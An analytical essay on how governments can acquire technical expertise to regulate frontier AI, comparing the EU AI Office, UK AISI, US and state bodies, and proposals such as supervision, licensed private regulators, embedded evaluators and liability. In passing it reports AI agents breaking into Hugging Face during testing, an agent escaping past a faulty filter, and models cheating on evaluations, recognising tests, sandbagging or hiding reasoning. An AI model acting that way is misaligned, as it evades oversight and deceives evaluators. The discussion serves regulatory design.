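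If a developer's information isn't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. In late November, it still seemed to be collecting information. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further by evaluating models and, where necessary, imposing fines or taking a model off the market. They argued that the AI Act's most demanding rules depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU must be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

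The office's powers also have a gap that a bigger staff couldn't fix. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear how far the Act covered the Hugging Face breach, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The office also gets expertise from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, four times the maximum size of the NRC's advisory committee. They serve two-year terms and advise on evaluation methods and on which models pose the largest risks, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The office's chief scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor.

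The office also planned to spend €9.08 million on contractors to study specific dangers, including cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the group working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Over three years, this group will identify ways someone could misuse a model, build tests for them and run these on frontier models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). If the other contracts last as long, the whole programme will cost about €3 million a year, less than a twentieth of UK AISI's budget.

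### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for and responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer.

DIGIT will receive New York's reports starting in January 2027. Neither state's law gives officials the right to test a model themselves. If a developer reports that an agent escaped because of a faulty filter, the state can read the explanation and ask about it, but it can't rerun the agent to check whether the filter was the cause.

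### How do they compare with nuclear and aviation regulators?

| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Can it test the technology? | Can it compel firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About 250, including 90 technical (August 2025) | About £66 million | Yes, if the developer agrees | No |
| CAISSI | No figure | $10 million | Yes, if the developer agrees | No |
| EU AI Office | Over 140, including 71 in the two enforcement units (2026) | No figure | Yes, with contractors' help | Yes |
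| California Office of Emergency Services | No figure for AI | No figure for AI | No | Only to report |
| New York's DIGIT | No figure | No figure | No | Only to report, from 2027 |
| NRC | 2,477 (June 2026) | $892 million requested for 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| FAA safety staff | About 7,500 | About $1.8 billion | Yes, but it delegates most of the work | Yes |

The NRC has about 26 employees for every US power reactor, but it can't watch each one as closely as that ratio suggests because it also regulates fuel factories, nuclear waste and radioactive materials in hospitals. The FAA's safety staff oversee airlines, repair shops and hundreds of thousands of pilots as well as aircraft makers. An AI regulator has far fewer sites to visit, and perhaps a dozen companies build the models that worry governments most.

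The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's certification unit is a better comparison, since it dealt with a single large manufacturer. It had 45 people and still failed to understand MCAS. If the EU AI Office assigned all 71 people in its two enforcement units to the ten most important developers, each company would get about seven.

AI also changes much faster than reactors or airliners. What NRC engineers learn from reviewing a reactor stays useful for decades. METR was still struggling to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI began releasing the more capable Astra in September. An evaluator's knowledge of one model helps with the next, but the old tests may be too easy or the new model may have learned to recognise them. A regulator therefore needs people who spend part of their time on research to keep up.

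Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the EU's safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people. The campaign group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The posts planned for 2027 would bring the two units to about 110 people. It is hard to say which target is right, because nobody has yet run a full evaluation programme under the AI Act and measured the staff time it takes.

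### Why AI experts are hard to hire

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring technical staff. In 2025 the EU AI Office advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, with very low tax, and ordinary US federal salaries top out a little below $200,000. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, according to Transformer, and a few have received hundreds of millions. CAISI's entire budget would cover ten salaries of $1 million.

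UK AISI has had more freedom on pay. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, made up of a normal civil service salary and a large allowance for technical skills. This is far less than a leading developer would pay, but it has been enough to attract some senior people, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

The EU's hiring rules also shrink its pool of candidates. The AI Office, which is in Brussels, can hire only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance nationalities. UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that Europe has few such experts and that many prefer to live in the United States or in cities like London and Paris.

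Hiring takes so long that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. At that time the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, but the 2026 figure of "more than 140" suggests it fell short.

In September 2026 the EU opened a much larger competition for 240 AI specialists to work across its institutions. Pay starts at €8,911, presumably a month, or about €107,000 a year. Candidates first take tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, then a multiple-choice test on their subject and a writing test, according to insider.gr's *Κομισιόν*. These tests aren't a good way to find people who can tell when a model is cheating, though they may help the EU treat thousands of applicants fairly.

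Security checks add further delays. US agencies normally give clearances only to citizens, but many of the country's AI researchers come from abroad. British vetting usually requires several years' residence in the UK for more sensitive work, so a researcher who has just moved from California may be unable to join some tests. A regulator can't simply drop these checks, because its staff may handle unreleased models and instructions for attacking computer systems.

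Conflict-of-interest rules are hardest on the people with the most relevant experience. US criminal law generally forbids federal employees from working on matters that affect their investments. Someone who left OpenAI or Anthropic for CAISI with shares in the company would usually have to sell them or stay out of decisions about it. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and anyone who sells before a stock market listing may give up a large gain. But an evaluator who stood to lose millions if a model failed a test would be unlikely to be impartial.

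Governments borrow experts as well as hiring them. The EU takes experts on secondment from national governments, which keep paying their salaries. A US law from 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some non-profits. These arrangements avoid low public pay scales, but the experts eventually return to their employers, so the agency has to make sure other staff have learned from them.

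People also move between public bodies. Friederike Grosse-Holz left UK AISI for the EU AI Office, and at least two of the office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025. These moves spread knowledge of how to test models but don't increase the total number of experts at public bodies.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that many of UK AISI's staff may work entirely on advanced models, outside any regulatory system. Some researchers probably prefer this to writing legal requests for documents. If Britain gave UK AISI the power to punish developers, recruiting might become a little harder and companies might voluntarily share less with it, but it would no longer depend on their goodwill.

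### Experts who aren't independent

A testing body can have excellent experts who don't decide what they study or publish. This was true of the US centre's staff even before the White House took a closer interest in the centre. In 2025, Wired reported that officials had told them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in AI models, according to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. Evaluators may know how to test for that, but it leaves them less time to work on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

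In Britain the risk comes more from dependence on companies. techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in credits and access to their models for the government's new biosecurity programme. The programme is separate from UK AISI, and its scientists may need those models to do useful work. But the support is voluntary, unlike the fees that reactor owners pay the NRC, and a company could decline to renew it. The government would then have to decide whether to regulate companies whose support it could lose.

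The EU AI Office both regulates AI and promotes it. It can fine developers, but it also has units for innovation and for excellence in AI and robotics, and part of its job is to improve Europe's competitiveness, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Before Fukushima, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to a ministry with a similar mix of aims. The conflict is probably weaker in Brussels because most of the leading developers are American, but that brings pressure from Washington instead. In 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump warned that Europe would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

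Contractors can also have opinions about how strict a regulator should be. SaferAI belongs to the FAR.AI group that will supply the AI Office with tests, and was one of the organisations behind a public letter urging the Commission to use its new powers firmly. That doesn't make its technical work unreliable, but a developer that fails one of its tests may cite the letter to dispute the result.

Different governments may end up relying on the same few specialists. SecureBio, another member of the FAR.AI group, builds biological evaluations for the EU and had already won a contract for such work from the US centre, according to SecureBio (2026). Sharing specialists avoids the waste of each government starting from nothing in such a specialised field. But if one of SecureBio's tests missed a dangerous ability, the US and the EU could both get the same wrong answer and treat their agreement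 as confirmation.

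## Can an AI regulator borrow its expertise?

A government that can't hire enough AI specialists can try to use specialists who work elsewhere. The EU AI Office already pays contractors to design some of its tests. Some proposals would hand much more of the technical work to private firms, the industry itself, courts or insurers. The table compares six designs and the auditing scheme California enacted in September 2026.

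| Design | Who supplies the knowledge | Who pays | Who can stop a release | What the regulator must still know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervision | Officials, using the developer's information | Usually the supervised firms, through fees | The regulator | How each developer works and where its evidence is weak |
| Licensed private regulators | Competing private companies | Developers | The private regulator, if its powers allow; the government indirectly | Whether each private regulator's methods work |
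| California's auditors | Private auditors | The company that hires them | Nobody | Whether an auditor is competent and independent |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside specialists working inside the developer | Unsettled | The developer | What a warning means and how serious it is |
| Industry peer review | Engineers from the industry | Member companies | The developer, under pressure from its peers | When a private warning has failed |
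| Federal commission | Its own staff and advisers | Taxpayers or developers | The commission, if Congress allows it | Enough to write rules and defend its decisions in court |
| Liability and insurance | Expert witnesses and underwriters | Developers, through damages and premiums | An insurer, but only if the law requires insurance | What evidence developers should keep |

### Supervising developers like banks

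US bank supervisors monitor the largest banks throughout the year rather than relying on an annual inspection. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supervisors spend most of their time reading reports from the banks, some of which arrive daily. They also meet regularly with managers to ask how particular decisions were made. Their main concern is whether the bank manages its own risks well, but they can examine the underlying data if an answer worries them.

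*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a GovAI post by Peter Wills, proposes something similar for AI. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, observe meetings and question employees. They would have discretion over how to respond, and might start by giving informal advice or sharing one developer's good practice with the others. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes or revoke a licence.

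With these powers, nobody has to decide in advance which evidence will matter. If a safety claim depends on how the developer scored runs in which a model cheated, a supervisor can ask for the logs without waiting for a new rule. Supervisors can also find out about unannounced models that a company uses internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, so a regulator that looked only at products on sale would have had no reason to examine them.

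But supervision relies much less on borrowed expertise than the other designs do, because officials still have to judge the information that developers supply. At the Federal Reserve's ratio, ten developers would need 150 to 200 supervisors. The EU AI Office's two enforcement units have 71 people, though Pour Demain and Axel Voss have suggested targets of 160 and 200 for the office. Wills accepts that governments won't match industry salaries, but thinks some experts would take less money for the chance to make decisions that matter.

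Wills also acknowledges that supervisors might become too deferential, use their discretion arbitrarily or gradually take on too many subjects. Their access to company secrets would make them a target for hackers. Agencies can reduce the risk of deference by moving supervisors between firms every few years and by examining one issue at several firms at once. An official who asked every developer how it scored cheating would soon see whose answer was unusual. Such comparisons also help with a weakness that critics identified after the 2008 financial crisis, which was that supervisors had examined banks one at a time and missed dangers that arose between them. A team that spends years with one AI developer could likewise miss that all developers rely on the same faulty benchmark.

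### Private regulators with a government licence

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license private companies to do most of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield was advising OpenAI when they wrote it, and Jack Clark is a founder of Anthropic.

One of their examples is self-driving cars. The government sets a maximum accident rate. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods can keep accidents within that limit, and every car company must hire a licensed regulator. A private regulator might collect driving data from the cars and use machine learning to find dangerous behaviour before it causes a crash. Car companies can switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, but they shouldn't be able to find a more lenient one, because the government checks the results and can revoke a licence.

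Hadfield and Clark think competition would attract money and engineers to inventing better regulatory tools, which they believe public bodies are bad at. Officials would also have fewer organisations to oversee, perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

This part of the argument is weaker for frontier AI because few companies build the most capable models. The paper itself warns that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. A private regulator with only two customers would lose half its business if one left, so it would have a strong reason not to upset either.

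The government also has to keep checking the organizations whose expertise it borrows. Hadfield and Clark give two examples of inadequate oversight. Credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight, misjudged risky investments before the 2008 crisis, and the FAA's supervision of Boeing was underfunded during the certification of the 737 MAX. They conclude that the quality of regulation is limited by a government's capacity and willingness to regulate.

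A government would also struggle to choose an outcome to measure. It can count car crashes every month, but it can't wait for epidemics started with an AI model's help before judging a regulator. Several years without such an epidemic would prove little, as with nuclear meltdowns. Officials would have to judge a private regulator by the quality of its tests, which requires much of the knowledge they had hoped to borrow. Licensed private regulators would therefore reduce the government's need for expertise most where accidents are frequent and easy to count.

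### California's auditors

California's SB 813 started out close to Hadfield and Clark's idea. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how it changed. In an early version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. Legislators dropped both ideas before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

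Under the final law, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors that have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits that companies need in order to comply with state law.

According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to undergo an audit to develop or release a model, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading. The main incentive to undergo an audit is legal, because in a lawsuit over harm from a developer's model, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California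 Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* finds the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour.

Under AB 1405, the developer can pay its auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Auditors also can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at that company in the previous 12 months. These are sensible rules against obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor will still want to be hired again the next year.

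The Government Operations Agency, which oversees state administration, has to consider whether each applicant has enough technical expertise. To help it set the criteria, the law requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. California therefore relies on outside experts even to judge the auditors' expertise, and some of those experts work for companies that the auditors will examine. Designated auditors must report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but the law doesn't require them to include what they found at each developer, so the reports may not show whether any model failed.

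Newsom ordered the agency on 18 September to work faster, so it now has until May 2027 to publish its criteria. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills and called for mandatory national requirements. The Alliance has a point about timing, since a standard written in 2027 could soon be out of date. The law requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, but those reviews will also require technical staff.

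### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. California may go further. Newsom's order gave the state's experts until 16 November to advise on placing designated auditors at frontier developers to check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

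A permanent evaluator could see much more than a visitor. Apollo Research had access to GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought for two days, while an evaluator who worked at OpenAI all year could compare the published tests with the ones the company left out, and might notice a problem during training, months before a release. METR's argument that outsiders need deep access to a developer's internal systems supports placing evaluators there permanently.

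But an evaluator can have close access to a developer without being independent of it. The resident inspectors at US nuclear plants work for the NRC, which can shut a plant down. The members of Boeing's certification unit also knew the aircraft well, but they were on Boeing's payroll. An embedded AI evaluator would be somewhere between the two, depending on who hires them, who can remove them and whether they need the developer's permission to publish.

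Changing how outside evaluators are funded could make them more like the NRC's inspectors. If each developer pays its own evaluators, a strict evaluator risks losing the contract. A public body could instead collect a fee from every developer and choose the evaluators itself. Stein and colleagues recommend paying for outside evaluators and government testing centres with a mix of public money and industry fees.

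Even a well-funded evaluator may only be able to warn the regulator. Suppose it reports that a new model often hides its reasoning, and the developer replies that the evaluator misread the logs. Someone at the regulator then has to decide who is right, quite possibly within days of the planned release. If nobody there can, the developer will probably release the model.

### An INPO for AI

David Victor, who sits on the advisory board of the nuclear industry's INPO, thinks embedded evaluators are not independent enough. In the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, he proposed that AI developers set up a body like INPO, whose inspectors come largely from nuclear companies other than the one being inspected. He thinks such a body is good at learning about new risks, which he distinguishes from imposing binding rules and penalties.

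Victor warns that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than useless, and the best AI engineers work in the industry. He doubts that AI companies would lend key employees to inspect a competitor or let a competitor's employees see their secrets. He would instead hire engineers who worry about AI safety and pay them well enough to stay. His plan is probably realistic, but permanent reviewers would gradually lose the current experience that makes INPO's borrowed operators useful.

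He would start with the large companies working in the United States, since a few of them control most of the frontier market. In July, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, had suggested a system of self-regulation based on parts of the financial industry. One such model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that monitors trading in US securities and is overseen by a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

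INPO also has a public regulator behind it, and needed the NRC's help to change Peach Bottom. Victor writes that firms regulate themselves partly because they fear that the government will otherwise step in, and that the US government seems to have lost its ability to intervene credibly in AI. Without the threat of intervention, a peer-review body could still spread useful lessons, but it would have trouble with a member that ignored it or a developer that refused to join. To help, the government would need the power to act and enough knowledge to recognise when peer review had failed, but it wouldn't have to understand every model.

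### A new federal commission

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) describes in more detail what an AI agency like the one Representative Ro Khanna wants might look like. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, proposes a commission of about five members with the power to investigate developers, require reports, write rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against an imminent or catastrophic threat. He leaves open whether AI companies should fund the commission and whether it should license them.

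Sunstein would prefer an independent commission, to reduce political pressure, but thinks that after recent Supreme Court decisions the Constitution probably doesn't allow Congress to create one. A president could publicly promise not to remove commissioners without good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. President Trump's firing of an NRC commissioner in 2025 suggests how much enforceable protection matters. Experts may stop making unwelcome findings if they are fired for them or expect to be.

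His notes, which he calls preliminary, cover the commission's powers and structure but not where it would find its experts. Salaries, security checks and conflict-of-interest rules would make hiring difficult, as they have elsewhere. The commission could borrow testers from CAISSI, contractors or universities, but it would have to explain its binding rules to a court, and developers would send their best engineers to challenge the weak parts.

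Congress has several less complete proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey from 18 November, describes most of them, and MeriTalk reports on a framework that Senator Maria Cantwell published in October.

| Proposal | Who would judge the technology | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Jay Obernolte, Republican, with support from both parties) | Independent auditors | The commerce secretary could suspend development, release or internal use in an emergency |
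| SAFE AI Act (Senator Mark Warner, Democrat) | A testing process led by NIST, CAISSI's parent body | None described |
| Cantwell's framework (Democrat) | Government testers and independent auditors, using NIST's standards | Auditors would have to confirm that safeguards meet federal standards before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Representative Ted Lieu, Democrat) | None described | The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
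| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Senator Bernie Sanders, independent, and Representative Greg Casar, Democrat) | A new federal agency | A ban on releasing superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until the agency exists |

An official can have the power to stop a model without the expertise to judge when to do so. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would first have to find that a developer's activity presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would presumably ask CAISSI, which can test models only with their developers' consent. An independent auditor might supply the evidence, but the secretary would still need someone to judge whether it justified halting a company's most valuable product.

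The Sanders and Casar bill has a similar problem. Its definition of superintelligence includes the abilities to accelerate AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Evaluators would have to measure those abilities before anyone could enforce the ban. METR had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol, so a developer and a regulator could plausibly disagree about whether a model met the definition.

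Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which improves the chances of some of these bills, but Trump remains president, and Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. Cantwell's framework would rely most on the government's own testers. She was the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee when she published it, and could return as its chair.

### Courts and insurers

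A government could also check less in advance and make developers pay for the harm they cause. Two bills before Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking incidents sue those who develop or operate the AI agents involved. Under such a law, Hugging Face might have had a clearer claim against OpenAI.

Courts borrow all their technical knowledge. Each side hires expert witnesses, and a judge or jury decides whom to believe. Lawyers can force a company to hand over internal documents, so a lawsuit may uncover evidence that an underfunded regulator never saw. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and a trial can take years. By then, the developer may have replaced the model several times. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and Wills argues that liability is poorly suited to society-wide dangers such as weapons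 development.

Insurance could move some of the judgement to before an accident. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the developer first and charge more for poor safeguards. Nuclear insurers can use INPO's scores and decades of operating records to do this. An AI underwriter has very little experience of serious losses, and the models it insures change every few months. It might hire the same few evaluators as everyone else.

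An insurer can stop a release only if the law requires developers to have insurance. Even then, someone has to decide how much cover to require. If they set it too low, the insurer will have little reason to worry about the worst accidents, because the public will bear most of their cost.

### Which tests should a government run itself?

A government can borrow expertise for some tests and run others itself. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU, to try to work out which tests belong in each group.

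They first ask how critical an audit is. Audits are more critical when the danger is uncertain or could seriously hurt outsiders, when checking the company's claims is expensive, or when the auditor needs sensitive information. A critical audit needs an independent auditor, either a public body or a specialist that the government appoints. They then ask who can do the work efficiently. A public body can manage a few audits of a concentrated industry but would struggle to test every new radio device, so the US leaves most of that work to private laboratories.

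Stein and colleagues rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on these four factors, and on public attention, market concentration and how specialised the auditors' skills are. They also estimated how many of a regulator's staff work on audits per $1 billion of industry revenue. The last column applies that ratio to the US generative AI industry in 2024, which they put at $25 billion.

| Audit | Average score | Public staff per $1 billion | Staff for a $25 billion industry |
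|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft safety | 2.43 | 28.9 | About 720 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 6.5 | About 160 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | 13.6 | About 340 |
| Credit ratings | 1.50 | 0.2 | About 5 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Almost none | Fewer than 1 |

Advanced AI's score ranges from 1.7 to 2.86 because nobody knows how dangerous it will become. If it proves as critical as aviation or nuclear power, Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction will need hundreds of staff for audits. They call this a rough first estimate and acknowledge that an industry's size doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs. For example, a developer can double its sales of one model without adding another model to test.

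Some of the study's other measurements are also crude, such as using the number of Google News results to measure public attention and salaries to measure how rare a skill is. More importantly, the study describes who does audits now but doesn't assess whether they work. It counts aviation as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage, although the FAA delegates most certification work to the manufacturers. An AI regulator that copied the FAA's staffing could therefore come to depend on the companies it regulates, as the FAA depends on Boeing.

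The study's second estimate is based on the tasks involved. If AI proves highly critical, Stein and colleagues expect a standard benchmark to take one to three people about a week. Having experts look for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, could take 10 to 100 people a month for each model. So could building the tools and software needed to bring out a model's full abilities. Judging all the evidence from a model's tests would take 3 to 20 people a month.

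These ranges allow a rough estimate of how much work a regulator could save by borrowing expertise. For ten models a year, judging the evidence would take about 3 to 17 full-time staff. Running the expert tests and the work on the models' full abilities would take another 17 to 167. Outsiders could therefore do most of the work, but the regulator would still need a small team that understood it. The ranges are very wide and date from early 2024, when models were much less capable.

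### What a buyer of expertise has to know

Anyone who buys a service they don't understand has trouble telling whether they got what they paid for. A regulator that borrows expertise has this problem even before it signs a contract, because it must decide which dangers to test for and which bidder could find them. A firm that excels at testing a model's knowledge of biology may not know how to catch a model that is deliberately underperforming. A firm may also submit the lowest bid because it plans to stop testing early.

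The regulator then has to check the work. Suppose a contractor carries out 20 evaluations a year and does five of them badly. If the regulator's staff repeat two at random, they have about a 45% chance of picking at least one bad one. If they repeat four, the chance is about 72%. A small team can therefore keep a contractor careful without redoing everything, but only if its members can recognise a bad evaluation when they repeat it, because staff who can only read the reports would find all 20 satisfactory.

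Sometimes the regulator also has to overrule a contractor. Two contractors might test the same model and reach opposite conclusions, or a contractor might call a model safe while the regulator's own staff have doubts. An agency without experts can only commission another opinion, and it will find it hard to defend its decision if the developer goes to court.

The Department of Energy's shortage of people qualified to supervise its weapons contractors and the FAA's ignorance of MCAS both support this argument.

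A regulator that borrows expertise can also lose knowledge over time, because people learn by doing the tests. Stein and colleagues note that private auditors and companies may keep what they learn to themselves, citing the financial auditors in the Enron scandal. They recommend that government testing centres do some audits themselves to build skills, and that the law give public bodies access to private auditors' information. In several of the industries they studied, public bodies learned enough from this access to write standard procedures, and private auditors gradually took over more of the work. A government that outsources the tests from the start would have to write those procedures without experience of testing.

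### Could generalists enforce simpler rules?

The best argument against needing deep technical competence is that a regulator can choose rules that don't require it to understand AI very well. The law could require developers to publish their safety plans and test results, keep logs for a year, report incidents within 72 hours, protect whistleblowers and hire an independent auditor. A competent lawyer or inspector can check each of these without having trained a model.

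Rules like this have advantages. A government can start enforcing them now, without having to outbid companies for engineers. Developers know what they have to do, and officials have less discretion to abuse. Companies also find it harder to overwhelm an official with technical arguments if the only question is whether a report arrived on time. If a company lies in a published document, an ordinary prosecutor may be able to prove it with emails.

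Disclosure also lets people outside the government do the technical work for free. For example, because OpenAI published two sets of biology scores for Astra, any researcher could see how much refusals affected the scores. Academics, journalists and rival developers may find mistakes that a small public agency would miss.

Stein and colleagues provide some evidence for this approach. They found that regulators can rely more on generalists when they oversee private auditors instead of examining the technology themselves. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews complex products directly, more than 70% of the people on auditing teams are technical specialists. For company accounts, the researchers count only two people at the Securities and Exchange Commission, but those two handle the budget and board appointments of a separate body that regulates accounting firms. These generalists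 can do their job because experts at that body inspect the auditors, and because accountants have had generations to agree on how to audit a company.

AI evaluators have no such agreement. An official can confirm that a developer hired a registered auditor, tested its model and published a score of 48 out of 100, but the developer could follow every rule even if a fifth of the test's tasks were broken. The FAA's paperwork audits of Boeing's factories and the NRC's limit on leaks at Davis-Besse had the same weakness.

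Better rules would catch some of these problems. The law could require developers to publish how they treated cheating and refusals, which software surrounded the model and who reviewed the failed tasks. A generalist could easily enforce these requirements, but it takes a specialist to know what to require, and new models will create problems that aren't on the list. A government might borrow a specialist for a few months to write the first version, but it would need to borrow one again every time the tests changed.

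Generalists could probably handle much of the routine work, such as checking deadlines, records and conflicts of interest. Stein and colleagues think private auditors could do most audits of companies' management and security, where methods are more mature. The argument for generalists is weakest when a regulator has to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release, because checking that the file is complete won't settle that question if the developer and its critics disagree about what the tests mean.

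## Do the nuclear and aviation precedents hold for AI?

The case for expert AI regulators often rests on comparisons with nuclear power and aviation. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's scale of dangerous capabilities before he quit, wants AI developers to adopt the layers of safeguards used in those industries, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. Representative Ro Khanna called for an AI agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

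The argument from precedent has three premises: AI resembles nuclear power and aviation in the ways that matter for safety, expert regulators were necessary to make those industries safe, and governments can get the same kind of expertise for AI. If any of these is false, AI regulators might still need experts for other reasons, but the history of the NRC and the FAA would no longer show that they do.

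### Is AI enough like a reactor or an airliner?

A reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, and engineers have agreed to express its risk as the yearly chance of core damage. Aviation has a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. AI has no equivalent. A developer can report that a model completed 48 of 100 tasks, but nobody knows how to convert that into a yearly chance of disaster. The developer would probably release another model before anyone worked it out.

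An AI model also has many more uses than an airliner. People use the same model to draft contracts and to look for flaws in a hospital's software, so its regulator needs to know about hacking and biology as well as machine learning. And some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it, a problem inspectors don't have with a reactor's cooling pump.

*When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) argues that nobody can directly analyse a deep-learning system or audit it against regulations, because its behaviour emerges from training instead of deliberate design. An auditor can trace a line of aircraft code to the requirement it meets, but a model's weights don't correspond to requirements this way.

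Aviation has mostly avoided this problem by keeping machine learning away from anything critical. *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) reports that the industry permits AI only in tasks that don't affect safety and bans machine learning during flight operations. The FAA's long record therefore contains little evidence on whether a regulator can judge machine learning systems.

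The best reply is that these differences concern the machines, while the worst regulatory failures involved firms knowing things their regulators didn't. TEPCO knew how high a tsunami could be, and Boeing knew how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. An AI developer similarly sees every test run, including the ones it leaves out of its report. Rapid change makes this worse. In Downer's view, the main reason to trust an airliner is its design's service record, and the FAA went wrong where the 737 differed from the earlier versions that had built up that record. An AI regulator would face a change like that every few months.

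This is a good argument that officials need to be able to question developers, but it doesn't show how much safer their questions would make AI. Judge and colleagues still want to adapt the expert agency to AI. They propose licences, compulsory disclosure and the power to intervene quickly, to contain the risks of today's models while researchers look for designs they can prove are safe.

### What research on the nuclear comparison has found

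In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four areas. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then found more in the reference lists of the relevant ones.

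| Area | Nuclear history the works use | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of the technology | The discovery of fission in 1938 and the first attempts at international control | Secrecy is hard to keep, so developers shouldn't postpone safety research until just before they build powerful AI |
| International security | Cold War rivalry and deterrence | Spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages a developer to release a less mature system sooner |
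| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Inspectors may find it easier to check chips than software |
| Domestic safety regulation | Nuclear power regulation, often alongside aviation, medicines and finance | The regulator needs deep technical expertise, and private auditors can add to it |

Only about seven of the 43 works mainly concern domestic safety regulation. Most of the others are about weapons, rivalry between states or treaties, and are little help in deciding how many engineers a regulator should hire. Hatz describes the works on domestic regulation as quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on existing methods.

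She also collected the main criticisms of the comparison. AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. AI is also software, which is hard to detect. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI is changing faster too, and people disagree much more about its dangers than they did about the dangers of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

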